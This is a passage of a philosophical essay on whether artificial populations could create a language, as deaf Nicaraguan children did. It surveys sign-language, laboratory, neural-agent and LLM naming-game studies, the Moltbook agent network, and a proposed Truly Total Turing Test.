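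Some new sign languages begin in villages rather than schools. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes these village sign languages, which tend to develop in small communities with an unusually high rate of deafness. Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language began this way about 90 years ago, with four deaf siblings and their family in a village in southern Israel. According to *The Body as Evidence for the Nature of Language*, the village now has about 4,000 people, about 150 of them deaf, and many hearing villagers also sign.

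The language developed the complex structure of established sign languages more gradually than the linguists who studied it expected. They had expected this to happen very quickly because children had adult signers to learn from and hearing neighbours who also signed.

Progress has also been uneven elsewhere. *Thematic roles* compares languages by whether signers have a consistent way to show who acted and who or what was acted on. The first generation of Central Taurus Sign Language, a Turkish language about 50 years old, apparently had none, but the second and third generations did. In Nicaragua, even the first cohort used sign order to distinguish a person or animal from the object it acted on. Their sign order was less consistent when one person or animal acted on another, although that is when viewers most need it to tell who did what.

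### What homesigners can think

Homesigners are strong evidence against the strongest version of the community requirement, which says that nobody can think without having shared a language with others. When a child changes a gesture because her mother has misunderstood it, the obvious explanation is that the child already had something in mind and wanted her mother to know it. She can't have taken the thought from a shared language, because she and her mother didn't have one.

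A defender could instead rely on Davidson's narrower view that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be false. Several studies in Nicaragua tested whether people could predict what someone with a false belief would do.

For *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) followed adult and adolescent signers for two years. In their picture story, described in Scientific American's *Ability to Guess Others' Thoughts Tied to Language Proficiency*, two boys put a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, and the other moves the toy while he is away. Participants then chose between two final pictures, one in which the boy who left looks under the bed and one in which he looks in the toy's new place. Pyers and Senghas also recorded whether participants used signs such as "think" and "know" to describe short videos.

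Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, explains that only people who used signs for mental states passed the false-belief task, and all of them belonged to the younger cohort. Two years later, many of the older signers had learned these signs and could pass too. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language drives this kind of understanding, and that social experience alone is not enough.

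In *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, Morgan and Kegl tested 22 deaf Nicaraguans aged 7 to 39. Those who had learned to sign late did worse on a false-belief test, but they still referred to the characters' thoughts or feelings when they retold a cartoon.

All of these people had joined a signing community. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four adult homesigners, aged 26 to 35, who had not. They compared the homesigners with six signers from the first Nicaraguan cohort and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

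In one test, an experimenter put a toy duck on a chair, took an instant photograph and laid it face down before the image had developed. The experimenter then replaced the duck with a truck and asked what the photograph would show. All four homesigners correctly answered that it would show the duck.

Another test used three plates holding one, two and four cookies. Each participant chose the plate of four as the best, tried a cookie and found it was a ceramic fake. When the experimenter asked again, everyone chose the plate of two. Someone who had not seen any of this then came in, and participants earned money if they correctly predicted which plate this person would choose first. A similar test used a matchbox that contained a key.

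| Group | Predicted the mistake about the cookies | Predicted the mistake about the matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies, as if the newcomer knew what they knew, so they weren't guessing. Gagne and Coppola concluded that decades of watching other people do not make up for the lack of a shared language. They also found that five first-cohort signers who had taken the same test ten years earlier had not improved. This makes the recovery that Tager-Flusberg describes look less complete. Gagne and Coppola note that the older signers in the earlier study had improved only on some kinds of task.

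The result suggests that a shared language helps people reason about each other's mistakes. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* cites similar delays among deaf children with hearing parents, even on tests that use very little language. But failing the cookie test doesn't show that homesigners have no beliefs. Half of the unschooled Spanish speakers also failed it, and they clearly had beliefs and had spoken Spanish all their lives.

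Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, argues that researchers should weigh language-delayed deaf people's results on theory of mind tests against how well they manage everyday activities that require complicated cooperation. He thinks the tests give no decisive reason to think they have a special social impairment. Tager-Flusberg, who accepts that language matters, expected that deaf Nicaraguans who failed the picture test would still look towards where a mistaken person would search, as toddlers do, but nobody had tested this by 2011.

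The cookie test also gives some evidence against Davidson's view. Before the homesigners predicted anyone else's choice, they had made the mistake themselves, discovered it and changed their minds. Davidson could reply that they had only learned to avoid a plate, without thinking that their earlier belief was false. But they also understood that a photograph could show a duck when there was a truck on the chair. It is hard to see why people who could correct their own choice and understand the photograph would be unable to grasp that they had been wrong about the cookies.

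None of this refutes the weaker version of the requirement, which any shared practice would satisfy, because homesigners have eaten, worked and gestured with their families since childhood.

### Languages made in the laboratory

Nobody recorded every conversation in Managua, so researchers have had to reconstruct how the language changed. In a laboratory, they can follow each step. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, did this with chains of adults, each of whom learned an invented language from the previous person's answers. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* sets out the design:

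1. The researchers generated 27 random strings of letters and paired them with 27 moving images. The images combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement.
2. The first participant studied pairs of strings and images, and then had to type the right strings for a selection of images.
3. The next participant learned those answers, including any mistakes, and took the same test. The third learned from the second, and so on.

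The languages became easier to learn and more structured, although no participant set out to improve them. At first, this was partly because people began to use one string for many images. When the researchers removed such duplicates before passing the language on, the strings developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* explains that structure builds up because a change lasts only if the next person can learn it. A string with regular parts is easier to learn than a random one, because a learner who forgets it can work it out again.

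This process may not need a human mind. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* reports that structure also emerged when non-human primates passed behaviour from one to the next. Some of the order in human languages may therefore come from repeated learning, which artificial agents can also do, rather than from an ability unique to humans.

Unlike the participants in Kirby's chains, those studied by Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari in *Larger communities create more systematic languages* communicated with each other. The study tested whether the size of the group mattered, using 144 Dutch-speaking adults divided into 12 groups of four and 12 groups of eight. Participants worked in changing pairs. One saw an unfamiliar shape moving across the screen and typed a made-up description, using only 15 letters and a hyphen, and no Dutch. The other had to pick out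 the right scene from eight. Everyone took part in about the same number of exchanges, so each pair in a large group met less often.

Many groups began with random words and ended with a simple grammar. In one large group, "wowo-ik" described a particular shape moving up and to the right, with "wowo" for the shape, "i" for up and "k" for right. The large groups developed systematic languages faster than the small ones, and their final languages were more systematic. Some of the small groups never developed a grammar and memorised a separate label for each scene.

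Raviv and colleagues trace the difference to the variety of words that people encountered. Four people can remember one another's odd labels, but eight people produce too many to remember, so a rule becomes more useful. By the end, members of the large groups understood each other about as well as members of the small groups, even though each pair had practiced less. Raviv and colleagues point out that a larger community of signers has also developed a more systematic language than a smaller one in the same amount of time.

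A group of eight people in a laboratory for five hours is very different from a speech community. *The Relationship Between Community Size and Iconicity in Sign Languages* notes that members of large communities also have to talk to strangers who may not share their knowledge or expectations, and that news may never reach everyone. These experiments also don't show that adults could create a first language, since every participant in Raviv's groups already spoke Dutch and knew that a description could have parts.

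### What the deaf children already had

The children in Managua had much less to start from than those Dutch adults, but they didn't start from nothing. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* explains that homesigners take their raw material from the gestures of hearing people around them, and the signs that Senghas and colleagues recorded still closely resembled those gestures. The children also grew up among people who already had names, shops, money and doctors, so they had to find signs for these things but didn't have to invent the things themselves.

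Senghas and colleagues suggest that once languages had separate parts, children who were good at finding and combining those parts would have learned the languages more easily, so natural selection could have favoured them. If so, deaf children who have never seen a sentence would still have inherited this ability from ancestors who spoke.

The Nicaraguan signers created a grammar and a vocabulary, but the society around them already had the rest of a sociolinguistic medium. Our ancestors must have developed all of it without any speakers to learn from, but nobody knows how many generations that took.

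## Whether artificial populations can create a language

The deaf children of Managua built a language within about twenty years. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have been trying to get populations of machines to do something similar. Their results are hard to compare because researchers use "language" for anything from an agreed letter of the alphabet to a code with a simple grammar.

One standard can serve for all artificial populations. Their members should share a medium that is new, not just taken over from people. They should be able to use it to talk about things in the world and to express things no one has expressed before, and newcomers should be able to learn it from those who already use it. Nicaraguan Sign Language meets all of these conditions, even though its first signs grew out of hearing people's gestures.

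### Cameras in front of a whiteboard

*The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) gives a full account of the best-known early attempt, which ran in the summer of 1999. Pairs of steerable cameras in Antwerp, Brussels and Paris faced whiteboards with coloured shapes pasted on them. An agent was a program that could control one camera, play games with the agent controlling the other, and then travel over the internet to another city. New agents had no words or categories.

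In each game, one agent picked a shape on the board and sent the other a word for it. The second agent guessed which shape the word meant and pointed to it by turning its camera. If the guess was wrong, the first agent pointed to the right shape.

The agents also had to develop the categories their words expressed. An agent could divide a dimension such as horizontal position in half, and then divide each half again. If only one shape was on the left of the board, "left half" was enough to pick it out. Agents kept the distinctions that proved useful and dropped the others.

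Steels uses a simpler version, the naming game, to explain how words spread. In this game, the hearer finds out directly what the speaker meant. In one simulation, an agent had to express "large" but had no word for it, so it made up "pida" from random syllables. Its partner had no entry for "pida", so the game failed, but the partner stored the word with its meaning. When the same two agents met again eleven games later, they communicated successfully with "pida".

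Different agents make up different words for the same thing, so each agent keeps a score for every word it has stored. Suppose a speaker has four words for "dark". It sends "pama", which has the highest score, and the hearer interprets it correctly. The speaker then raises the score of "pama" by 0.1 and lowers the scores of the other three.

| Word for "dark" | Score before the game | Score after it |
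|---|---|---|
| pama | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| coba | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| zapo | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| bila | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The hearer also raises its score for "pama" as a word for "dark" and lowers its score for any other meaning it had linked to "pama". If the game fails, both agents lower the score of the link they used. A word that many agents already prefer succeeds more often, so its score rises and more agents prefer it. With five agents and five meanings, every agent preferred the same five words after 250 games, although no agent had a list of the words the others used.

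Newcomers can learn such a vocabulary if they do not arrive too quickly. Steels started with 20 agents with a shared vocabulary. Newcomers learned the existing words when he added one every 1,000 games, but the population lost its shared vocabulary when he added one every 50.

The cameras produced similar results under much worse conditions. Over four months, nearly 2,000 agents played 400,000 games and created 8,000 words, of which about 100 formed a stable core. Eight words accounted for roughly 80% of use. "Wogglesplat" meant left and "kazozo" meant green. In the first 200,000 games, the success rate was usually between 70% and 80%.

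People influenced this vocabulary, because anyone could create agents on a website and teach them words. The eight most common words included "rouge" for red and "down" for the bottom of the board. At one point the agents were using "green" for red, and Steels began teaching his own agents "rouge" instead. During a second run in 2000, a group of users, mostly students from the University of Hull, taught their agents an agreed set of words and sent them all to Paris. By their own count, they soon had nine of the top twenty words, including "msixtytwo", presumably after the M62, the motorway that runs towards Hull. But the agents in the simulations reached agreement without human teachers, so people seem to have had more influence on which words became common than on whether the agents agreed at all.

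In *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, Steels, Kaplan and colleagues list what they had to build in. They programmed the rules of the game and the willingness to cooperate, and gave all the agents the same kind of senses and the ability to reproduce each other's words perfectly. The agents also relied on pointing. When the cameras slipped out of alignment, agents pointed at the wrong shapes and their shared vocabulary broke down.

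By the five-part standard, this is still a good result. The vocabulary was mostly new, the agents largely shared it, it referred to shapes on a real board, and newcomers learned it. It was open-ended only in that agents could keep coining words. An agent might use "malewina" for something high up, far to the left and not very red, but no part of the word meant "left". The agents also could not describe something new by combining old words, as the signers in Managua did with "roll" and "descend".

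### Neural networks in a guessing game

Over the past decade, researchers have mostly used neural networks as the agents. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) describes the usual set-up, called a referential game. One network sees a target object and sends a string of initially meaningless symbols. The other sees several objects and must pick the target. Both receive a reward if it succeeds, and training makes them more likely to repeat what they did.

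By 2017, several teams had reported that networks in such games developed codes that people could interpret. Many of these codes were compositional, which means their parts had their own meanings, as "wowo" and "ik" did for Raviv's Dutch participants. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) showed in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* that such codes emerge much less automatically than it had seemed.

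The researchers used 64 imaginary objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A questioning agent had to find out two features of an object, such as its colour and shape, that only an answering agent could see. The two agents took turns sending single symbols, two each, and then the questioner gave its answer. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, which had familiar features in new combinations.

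| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Correct on familiar objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | Wiped between answers | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols each, the agents in effect wrote a codebook. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that stood for the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both meant a filled red triangle. This worked perfectly for objects in the codebook, but not for others.

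Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to three questions and twelve answers, one for each feature. They expected this to force the agents to name the features separately, but the agents used a code in which the answerer's second symbol meant nothing without the first. Each symbol got a consistent meaning only when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and wiped its memory between answers. The questioner sent X to ask about colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and an answer of 1 to the colour question always meant blue.

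The agents had no reason to develop anything more elaborate than a codebook, because a codebook works well when there are only 64 objects, just as memorised labels worked for some of Raviv's small groups. But the researchers did much to produce the compositional code, by tightening the rules until it appeared. One rule made an agent forget the earlier conversation each time it spoke, which is a more severe limit than people have on their memories.

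Common words tend to be short in human languages, which saves effort. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found the opposite pattern in artificial networks. They gave a speaking network 1,000 inputs, of which the most common came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. In the runs they compared most closely with human languages, messages could be up to 30 symbols long. The networks communicated almost perfectly, but they used long messages for nearly everything and the longest for the most common inputs.

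Long messages were easier for the listening network to tell apart, and the speaking network wasn't penalized for sending them. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty for length, common inputs began to get shorter messages. They also cite an experiment in which people preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort. The odd code therefore seems to come more from the lack of a length penalty than from any deep difference between networks and people. A length penalty stands in for the breath and time that talking takes, so it seems a fairer addition than wiping an agent's memory.

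It can also be unclear what the symbols are about. Suppose two networks have to tell apart photographs from 500 categories, such as dogs and lorries. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that the networks need not develop words for these categories, because they might need as few as two symbols to compare the brightness of patches in the two pictures. In one such game, the signals probably carried this kind of shallow information, which was about the pictures themselves and hardly about what they showed.

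### What neural agents can do in 2026

Most of these experiments used only two networks, one that always spoke and one that always listened. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (November 2026), Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues removed both restrictions. They describe their study as the first to train whole populations of networks that both speak and listen, with no central control and no examples of human language. Each network learned only from its own games. After a game, the listener also adjusted itself to be more likely to use the speaker's symbol when its own turn came to speak.

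A population of agents can communicate very well without having a language in common. The researchers measured how often agents succeeded and how often two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene. In one test with photographs of everyday objects, populations of ten agents succeeded 99.6% of the time and agreed on the symbol 94% of the time. When half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, they still succeeded 98% of the time, but the speakers agreed on less than 2% of symbols. Each speaker had a private code, and the listeners had learned all of them.

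The method also worked with 1,000 agents, which succeeded in about 96% of games and agreed 92% of the time. Newcomers learned a code more easily when the population agreed on it more. In a colour-naming game with 100 agents, a newcomer needed about 10,000 games to understand the populations that agreed least, and under 5,000 to understand those that agreed most.

The symbols did not match human words very closely, but some did correspond to what the agents saw. In games with photographs of celebrities, the agents tended to use symbol 71 for smiling, young faces with blond hair, and symbol 93 for older men with grey hair.

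This clearly improves on the earlier work in how widely the agents share their code and how well newcomers learn it, but not in what the agents can express. Each message is a single symbol from a fixed stock of 100, so there is no grammar, and the agents, unlike the Talking Heads, cannot coin a new symbol when they need one. Toquebiau and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest longer messages as the natural next step. They also cite earlier simulations of how word order and case marking could emerge, but each studied only one feature of language.

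### Language models that agree on a letter

Language models, unlike agents that begin without a language, can already produce fluent sentences. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) asked whether a group of language models would settle on a convention that nobody had chosen for it. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025.

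The experiment was another naming game. In the main version, each population had 24 agents, all running the same model. The researchers repeatedly picked two at random, and each had to choose a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own score and gave it a list of its last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points. They did not mention the wider population.

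Matches were rare at first, but then one letter became dominant. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 also agreed at a similar speed, and populations that could choose from all 26 letters reached agreement too.

When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, populations always settled on A, because single agents already strongly preferred it. A less obvious bias appeared when Llama 3.1 agents could choose only between Q and M. On their first move they chose M 50.8% of the time, which is no different from chance. By their third encounter they chose it 56.3% of the time, and from there M tended to spread.

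Ashery and colleagues traced this to how an agent reacts to mixed experience. After an agent played M while its partner played Q, and then played Q while its partner played M, it went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing an agent with no history could not have revealed this difference.

That gives some support to Schweizer's idea of testing populations, but less than it might seem to, because the population only revealed a tendency that each agent already had. The researchers found this cause by giving individual agents different histories and recording what they chose.

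They also tested how firmly a population holds on to its convention. Once everyone had agreed on a letter, they added agents that always used the other one. The share needed to convert the whole population ranged from 2%, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their less favoured letter without any outside pressure. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Schweizer requires a kind of mind to sustain its medium as well as create it, and a population that a single agent can convert does not sustain its convention well.

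The agents shared conventions that nobody had imposed, but the letters came from a list and did not name anything. The agents had agreed on letters as drivers agree to keep to the left. A language requires this kind of agreement, but it isn't enough to let anyone say that the hamburger is burned.

### An invented language for Llama

In *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024), two copies of Llama 3 70B talked about 27 items that varied in shape, colour and number. The models read descriptions of the items and saw no pictures. For each simulation, the researchers made up a starting vocabulary of random words, such as "watopo" and "nafa", so similar items had unrelated names.

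The models learned from a list of items and their words, included in the instructions each time, rather than through further training. At first they reproduced only 45% of the words correctly, even though the list contained the answers. People do worse on a comparable task.

The two models then talked for four rounds of 30 exchanges. The list now left out the item the speaker had to describe, so the speaker had to work out a word from the words for other items. Whatever it produced became its new word for that item. Across 15 simulations, similar items came to have more similar words, and the models reused parts of words more often. They also communicated well enough to pick out the right items. When the researchers tested the models on 12 new items, those with a more structured language extended it more systematically.

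Kouwenhoven and colleagues also passed languages from one generation of agents to the next. The languages became easier to learn, but some lost so many distinctions that one word covered many items. The researchers say this is unlike human language, although much the same happened at first in Kirby's transmission chains.

These languages come closer to meeting the whole standard than the letters in the naming game. The vocabulary changed into something the researchers had not designed, two agents shared it and could extend it to new items, and later agents could learn it. But the models already had English words for red, circle and three. The instructions also listed shape, colour and number separately, and the researchers acknowledge that this format "invites" a model to build words from those features. Llama therefore only had to relabel distinctions that people had already drawn, whereas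 the Talking Heads agents had to work out for themselves that position or colour was worth naming.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a social network for agents based on language models, launched in January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post. It is far larger than any experiment so far. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that within weeks it had more than 1.5 million registered agents, in thousands of communities that agents had created.

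*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, and their posts converged on the norms of the communities they posted in. They also enforced those norms, even across community boundaries. This matters because Burge's patient depends on people who will correct him, and agents that correct each other do at least part of what those people do.

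In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) reports much less promising results from the first three and a half days. Some 6,000 agents wrote about 115,000 comments, and 93.5% got no reply. More than a third of all messages were exact copies of a few popular templates. Agents can hardly correct each other's use of words if they rarely reply. Feng and colleagues studied a longer period, so conversation may have improved after the opening days, but the two studies' measures are too different to tell.

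The nearest thing to new vocabulary in Holtz's data is the phrase "my human", which appeared in 9.4% of distinct messages. The agents may well have picked it up from people who post in the voice of their dog or cat, who have called themselves "my human" for years. Holtz's finding that the phrase has no parallel in human social media therefore seems too strong.

It is also hard to know who was behind the posts. People set up the agents and can tell them what to post, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* mentions continuing disputes about how many accounts belonged to real agents and how much humans took part. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites press reports that called the site "peak AI theater" and suggested that human pranksters had written some of the bots' talk of a takeover.

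Even a genuine agent that follows a norm need not have learned it from other agents. A language model was trained on text from many human forums, so it may behave like a forum member from its first post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts a change in an agent's behaviour as socialisation only if it comes from sustained interaction with other agents, and not from outside influences or drift that would have happened anyway.

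A month is also too short to show that a norm or a phrase lasts. Nicaraguan Sign Language has passed from older to younger signers for over forty years. Similar evidence from Moltbook would require new agents to learn a usage there that they could not have learned from human text, and to keep using it after the agents that started it were gone.

### Where the machines start from

The table applies the same standard to all of these populations.

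| Population | New? | Shared? | Open-ended? | About the world? | Passed on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking Heads | Mostly | Largely | New words, but no grammar | Shapes on a board | Yes |
| Kottur's agents under the tightest rules | Yes | By two agents | New combinations of 12 features | Imaginary objects | Not tested |
| Toquebiau's agents | Yes | Yes | No | Colours and photographs | Yes |
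| Ashery's language models | Only the choice of letter | Yes | No | No | Not tested |
| Kouwenhoven's language models | Partly | By two agents | New combinations of 3 features | Written descriptions | Yes |
| Moltbook | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agents' words refer | Mostly through human text |

Only Moltbook has a fully open-ended medium, and people made that medium. This is to be expected because language models become fluent by learning from an enormous body of human writing, so they never start in the position of people who had no language. Any language they create might owe its structure to the languages they have already learned.

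If a thousand copies of a current model agreed to stop using human words and developed their own language, complete with verbs and a past tense, this would not show that models can create a language from nothing. The words might be new, but the models would have already read billions of sentences with verbs in them, as well as grammar textbooks and articles about Esperanto. Similarly, J. R. R. Tolkien invented several languages with elaborate grammars, but nobody takes this as evidence that people can create a language from nothing, because he had studied languages all his life. The evidence that people can do so comes from deaf children who created a language without ever having seen a sentence.

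*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes the same problem in research on machine consciousness. A language model that uses the word "I" may just be repeating a pattern from human text. Wu and Xiao therefore trained two small networks that had no language and no built-in representation of themselves. Each network had access only to its own state but needed information about its partner's, and they could communicate with just seven symbols. The networks learned to send messages about their own states and to detect when the echo of a message differed from the intended message.

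These networks could not have copied this from human writing, but their whole world was ten steps long. Wu and Xiao also admit that even such agents start with some human influence, because people who have a language designed the task, the networks and the rewards.

As of November 2026, the agents that begin without human language had still produced only small codes, and the agents that have a full language had learned it from us. None of these populations has created a language, as a few hundred schoolchildren did. The AI systems that can prove famous theorems learned from human text, while the networks that start without it are tiny by comparison and are given tiny problems. A pair of networks that only has to tell 64 objects apart has no use for a past tense, and Kottur's experiments suggest that agents develop no more structure than the game requires. Nobody has yet seen neural networks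 create a language, but the small codes are weak evidence that they can't.

The comparison with our ancestors is also less fair to these networks than it looks, because people who lived before language could already recognise animals, follow one another's gaze, hunt together and bring up children. Most networks in these experiments start with random settings and none of these abilities, though some of Toquebiau's agents received their photographs through a network that had already learned to process images. The first speakers therefore had far more to start with than the small networks do, but far less than language models. Machines that had learned to see, move about and work together without being exposed to human language would be much closer to where people began.

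## What a test of a whole kind of mind would have to show

Schweizer describes the Truly Total Turing Test in only a few sentences. The test is for a community of machines of one cognitive type. The machines start in surroundings like those our ancestors had before language, and nobody gives them any words. They pass if they can produce and sustain a sociolinguistic medium comparable to ours. Machines that could see, move about and work together, but had never been exposed to a human language, would be good candidates.

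Anyone who wanted to run the test would have to fill in the details. One version might go like this:

1. Engineers build a few hundred robots with the same architecture and the same ways of learning, and keep all human speech and writing away from them.
2. They put the robots on an island where it pays to cooperate, for example in finding power and repairing one another. Then the engineers leave.
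3. New robots arrive from time to time and have to learn whatever signals the others use.
4. After a set period, judges examine the result. They check whether the robots share a new medium, can use it to say new things about the world, and have passed it on to the newcomers. They also look for practices that settle what the words mean, such as correcting one another and relying on robots that know more.

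It is hard to decide how long such a test should last. Schweizer points out that humans took tens of thousands of years to show what they could do. He suggests using computer models to run the history of an artificial community much faster than real time. A simulation would have to run at 10,000 times real speed to fit 20,000 years into two.

Simulation is a particular problem for Schweizer, who holds that people's word "water" refers to water because they have dealt with it. Simulated robots would have dealt only with numbers in a computer, so by his standard their word would refer at best to simulated water. A simulation could still show that robots of this type can create a language, much as a flight simulator can show that a pilot can land. But programmers would have to write the robots' whole world in advance, including everything they might need to talk about, and could easily make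 it fit the language they hoped to see.

### Judging people by the human record

Schweizer first argued for the test in 1998 from the evidence people use to judge that someone is intelligent, and only later based it on social externalism. Suppose a stranger talks sensibly about the news. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, we can take this as a sign of intelligence because we know that human beings have developed languages, written scientific treatises, composed symphonies and invented games. Machines have no comparable record, so the same conversation is weaker evidence from a machine. If machines built up such a record, an ordinary Turing Test would be enough to judge one of them.

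AI systems have already proved famous theorems, and those proofs surely belong in any such record. Schweizer could answer that the systems worked within mathematics, a practice people created, after learning from what people had written.

Graham Oppy and David Dowe, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, doubt that we grant intelligence to other people because we know what humanity has achieved. They seem right about how people judge one another. A four-year-old who has never heard of a symphony still assumes that her grandmother understands her. Harnad's account is simpler: we all use some form of Turing Test on one another. If someone can do everything a person with a mind can do, we have no basis for doubting that they have one.

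Schweizer could respond that he is explaining what justifies these judgements, not what people think about when they make them. A shopper accepts a banknote without thinking about who printed it, but this is reasonable only because most notes are genuine. If good forgeries began to circulate, she would have to ask where a note came from. Similarly, the human record may justify our assuming that people who speak fluently have minds that could have produced language, but a machine may be fluent only because it has copied us.

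This response explains why origins might matter as evidence, but the justification can't start with the record, which consists of things that individual people did. Anyone who counts a treatise as an achievement has already judged that it took intelligence to write, and could have made that judgement by reading it. The first people to speak also had no treatises. A visitor from another planet who watched them plan a hunt and teach their children could have credited them with minds before anyone wrote a symphony.

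Schweizer's worry about copying remains. An examiner can find out whether a student worked out a clever answer or had read it somewhere by asking her something she can't have seen before, and we can test a single machine the same way. A population of machines that created a language without human help would provide especially strong evidence against copying, but testing a single machine could provide some.

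### How a capable kind could fail

Someone who tested deaf Nicaraguans in 1970 would have found no shared sign language, and might have concluded that people of their kind couldn't create one. Within fifteen years, deaf children in Managua were creating one. Unlike the deaf adults who had stayed at home, these children had met each other, but they had the same kind of mind.

A capable population could also fail the test for other reasons. If our ancestors had brains ready for language before they began to speak, they would have failed if tested too early. Robots with poor hearing and clumsy hands might be unable to make enough different signals. A population might also have too little to talk about, like the networks that only had to tell 64 objects apart, for which a codebook was enough.

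A human control group would help. If people given the same tasks, and only the robots' beeps to communicate with, also failed to develop a language, the tester should attribute the failure to the island. But human adults would already have a language, and it would be wrong to raise children without one as an experiment. The best available comparison is with homesigners, though they had families and a human society around them. Testers could instead keep changing the conditions. Repeated failure would make it less likely that the robots had the ability, but they might still succeed under conditions that hadn't been tried.

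### How a population could pass with help

A population could also pass because its designers had built the language in. If copies of a language model replaced every English word with a new one, most judges would recognize that the language wasn't really new. A more careful designer might give the robots a complete grammar and vocabulary but program them to introduce these gradually over many generations. The judges might then think they were watching a language develop.

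Schweizer's worry that designers can tailor a robot to the society it will enter applies to the island too, so the judges should include conditions the designers could not have foreseen. They could run the test several times in different places. Deaf communities in Nicaragua and Israel developed different sign languages, so if every population of robots arrived at the same words, the judges should suspect someone had supplied the words. The judges could also introduce something unexpected, such as a plant whose sap corrodes metal. The robots would have to agree on a word for it and decide whether the word covered a similar plant with harmless sap.

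The judges can't disallow all built-in help, because natural selection may have given human children some too, as Senghas and colleagues suggested. Engineers who gave robots an equally good way of learning would only be matching what children may already have. Kottur and colleagues went further by tightening the rules until their agents produced a compositional code. It is hard to say exactly when help becomes too much, since natural selection also kept changing our ancestors over many generations.

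### Does a kind have to pass?

Early in his 2012 paper, Schweizer says that behavioural tests for intelligence "do not provide a necessary condition". At most, passing an adequate test allows a tester to credit a system with intelligence. But he closes the paper by demanding a demonstration. Taken literally, that demand would make passing necessary, so a type that never had a fair chance to pass could not have parity.

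If passing the test is only evidence of the ability, a type that nobody has tested, or that has failed under poor conditions, may still have the ability. Other evidence could also count. For example, engineers might understand how a robot learns well enough to predict that a group of such robots would develop a language, just as they can predict that a bridge will hold a lorry before one drives across it.

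Even a clear pass would not show what any individual can do. Humans as a kind have created languages, but a doctor still has to examine an injured patient to find out whether he understands speech. A robot from a population that passed might also be damaged or badly trained, so it would need its own test.

### Would we recognise the language?

If the robots on the island exchanged bursts of radio signals, the judges could learn a good deal about the signals before they understood any of them. If one robot finds a broken bridge and sends a signal, and a second robot that has not seen the bridge then takes another route, the signal probably carried information about the bridge. If a newcomer uses a signal in an unusual way, changes its use after an older robot responds, and keeps to the new use, the older robot may have corrected it. But a honeybee's dance also directs other bees to flowers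 they have not seen, so the judges would need to know roughly what the robots' signals meant to decide whether their medium was comparable to ours.

The judges might find this difficult even if the robots had a language. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think it plausible that advanced AI systems have alien content, meaning content that humans do not or cannot express. Some of it might be only mildly alien. If the robots could sense magnetic fields, they might have a word for places where a compass would give a false reading, and the judges could learn that word with a compass. Other words could be much harder to learn. A robot that takes two hundred measurements at once might use a word to classify situations by a pattern too complicated for any human to keep in mind. The judges could list every occasion when the robots used that word and still not see what the occasions had in common.

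Davidson thought there was a limit to how alien a language could be. Someone with no dictionary for an unknown language can work out what its speakers mean only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and that their wants make sense. For example, if they make the same sound whenever it rains, the interpreter supposes that they believe it is raining. Davidson concluded that if we couldn't interpret any of a creature's sounds in our own language, we would have no reason to regard them as speech. The judges could therefore recognise a language with some untranslatable words, because they could understand the rest, but never a wholly untranslatable one.

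This is a sensible rule for the judges, but it doesn't show that such a language is impossible. The robots might understand one another while the judges heard only noise. The test would therefore favour populations with interests like ours, because people could decode talk about storms and broken bridges more easily than talk about patterns in two hundred measurements.

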